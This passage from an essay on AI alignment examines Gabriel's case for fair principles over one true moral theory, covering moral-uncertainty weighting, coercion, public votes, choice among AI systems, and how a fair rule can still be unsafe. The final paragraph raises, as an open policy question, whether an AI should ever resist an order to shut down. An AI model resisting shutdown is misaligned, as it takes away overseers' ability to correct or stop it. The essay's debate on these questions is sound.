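Claiming that coercion is wrong is also in some tension with pleading uncertainty about morality. Defenders can reply that people are surer about coercion than about most moral questions. But developers might then justify their rules with a method designed for uncertainty, such as one that scores each option under several moral theories and weights the scores by each theory's plausibility. If sending the headache patient to hospital scores −1 under a theory with 70% weight and +5 under a theory with 30% weight, the total is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 5 = 0.8, so the system should send her. Critics could object that somebody still has to choose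 the weights and decide how to compare the scores.

A public process also rests on moral assumptions, such as that everybody's vote should count equally. Some of the people affected may reject these assumptions, and the process can't justify them because it depends on them. Even if everyone accepts the process, they may agree on too little to regulate a powerful system. Developers would then have to add rules that some people reject, which brings back the coercion that the process was supposed to justify.

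Finally, experts could avoid coercion without consulting the public by ensuring that people can always choose among AI systems with different rules. This could work well for advice about headaches, because a cautious patient could pick a cautious system. But people living under a single system powerful enough to shape the whole world would have no alternative, so the coercion argument is strongest in this case, where the stakes are also highest.

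### Fair principles can still be unsafe

Gabriel has a related reason for preferring fair principles to a search for the true moral theory. People with different moral beliefs can endorse fair principles on reflection. A Christian and an atheist may never agree on why a system should be honest with patients, but both can accept that it should be. People who expect to live under the same system then have a reason to accept it even if they never resolve their moral disagreements.

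He doesn't think copying the public's behaviour would achieve this. People don't always choose what they ought to. Developers who train a system on large amounts of human data still have to decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel or unreasonable. Endorsement on reflection is a more demanding test than a simple vote, because people have to consider the principles and still accept them.

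But a fair procedure doesn't ensure a safe result. Suppose a representative assembly hears every side and agrees that an AI system should respect patients' own choices about medicines. Nobody mentions that ibuprofen can be dangerous in combination with two other drugs that some patients take, so the rule contains no exception or warning. A patient who takes both drugs could have a fair say in the rule and still damage her kidneys by following the AI's advice. More reflection would help only if it included somebody who knew about the interaction.

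Gabriel's own distinction between two goals for alignment allows this reply. The minimal goal is to tie an AI system to some plausible set of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while the more ambitious one is to find the best values for a whole society. He warns that a safe system may still be far from what people truly want. Conversely, people may reach a fair agreement on what they want without knowing which rules are safe.

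Developers can reduce the problem by testing factual claims separately and putting only questions of value to a vote, but some rules involve both. Whether an AI system should ever resist an order to shut down depends on people's values and on technical risks that few members of the public have studied. If a fair assembly chose a rule that most safety researchers considered reckless, the developers would have to either accept the danger or overrule the people whose agreement was supposed to give them the right to build the system.
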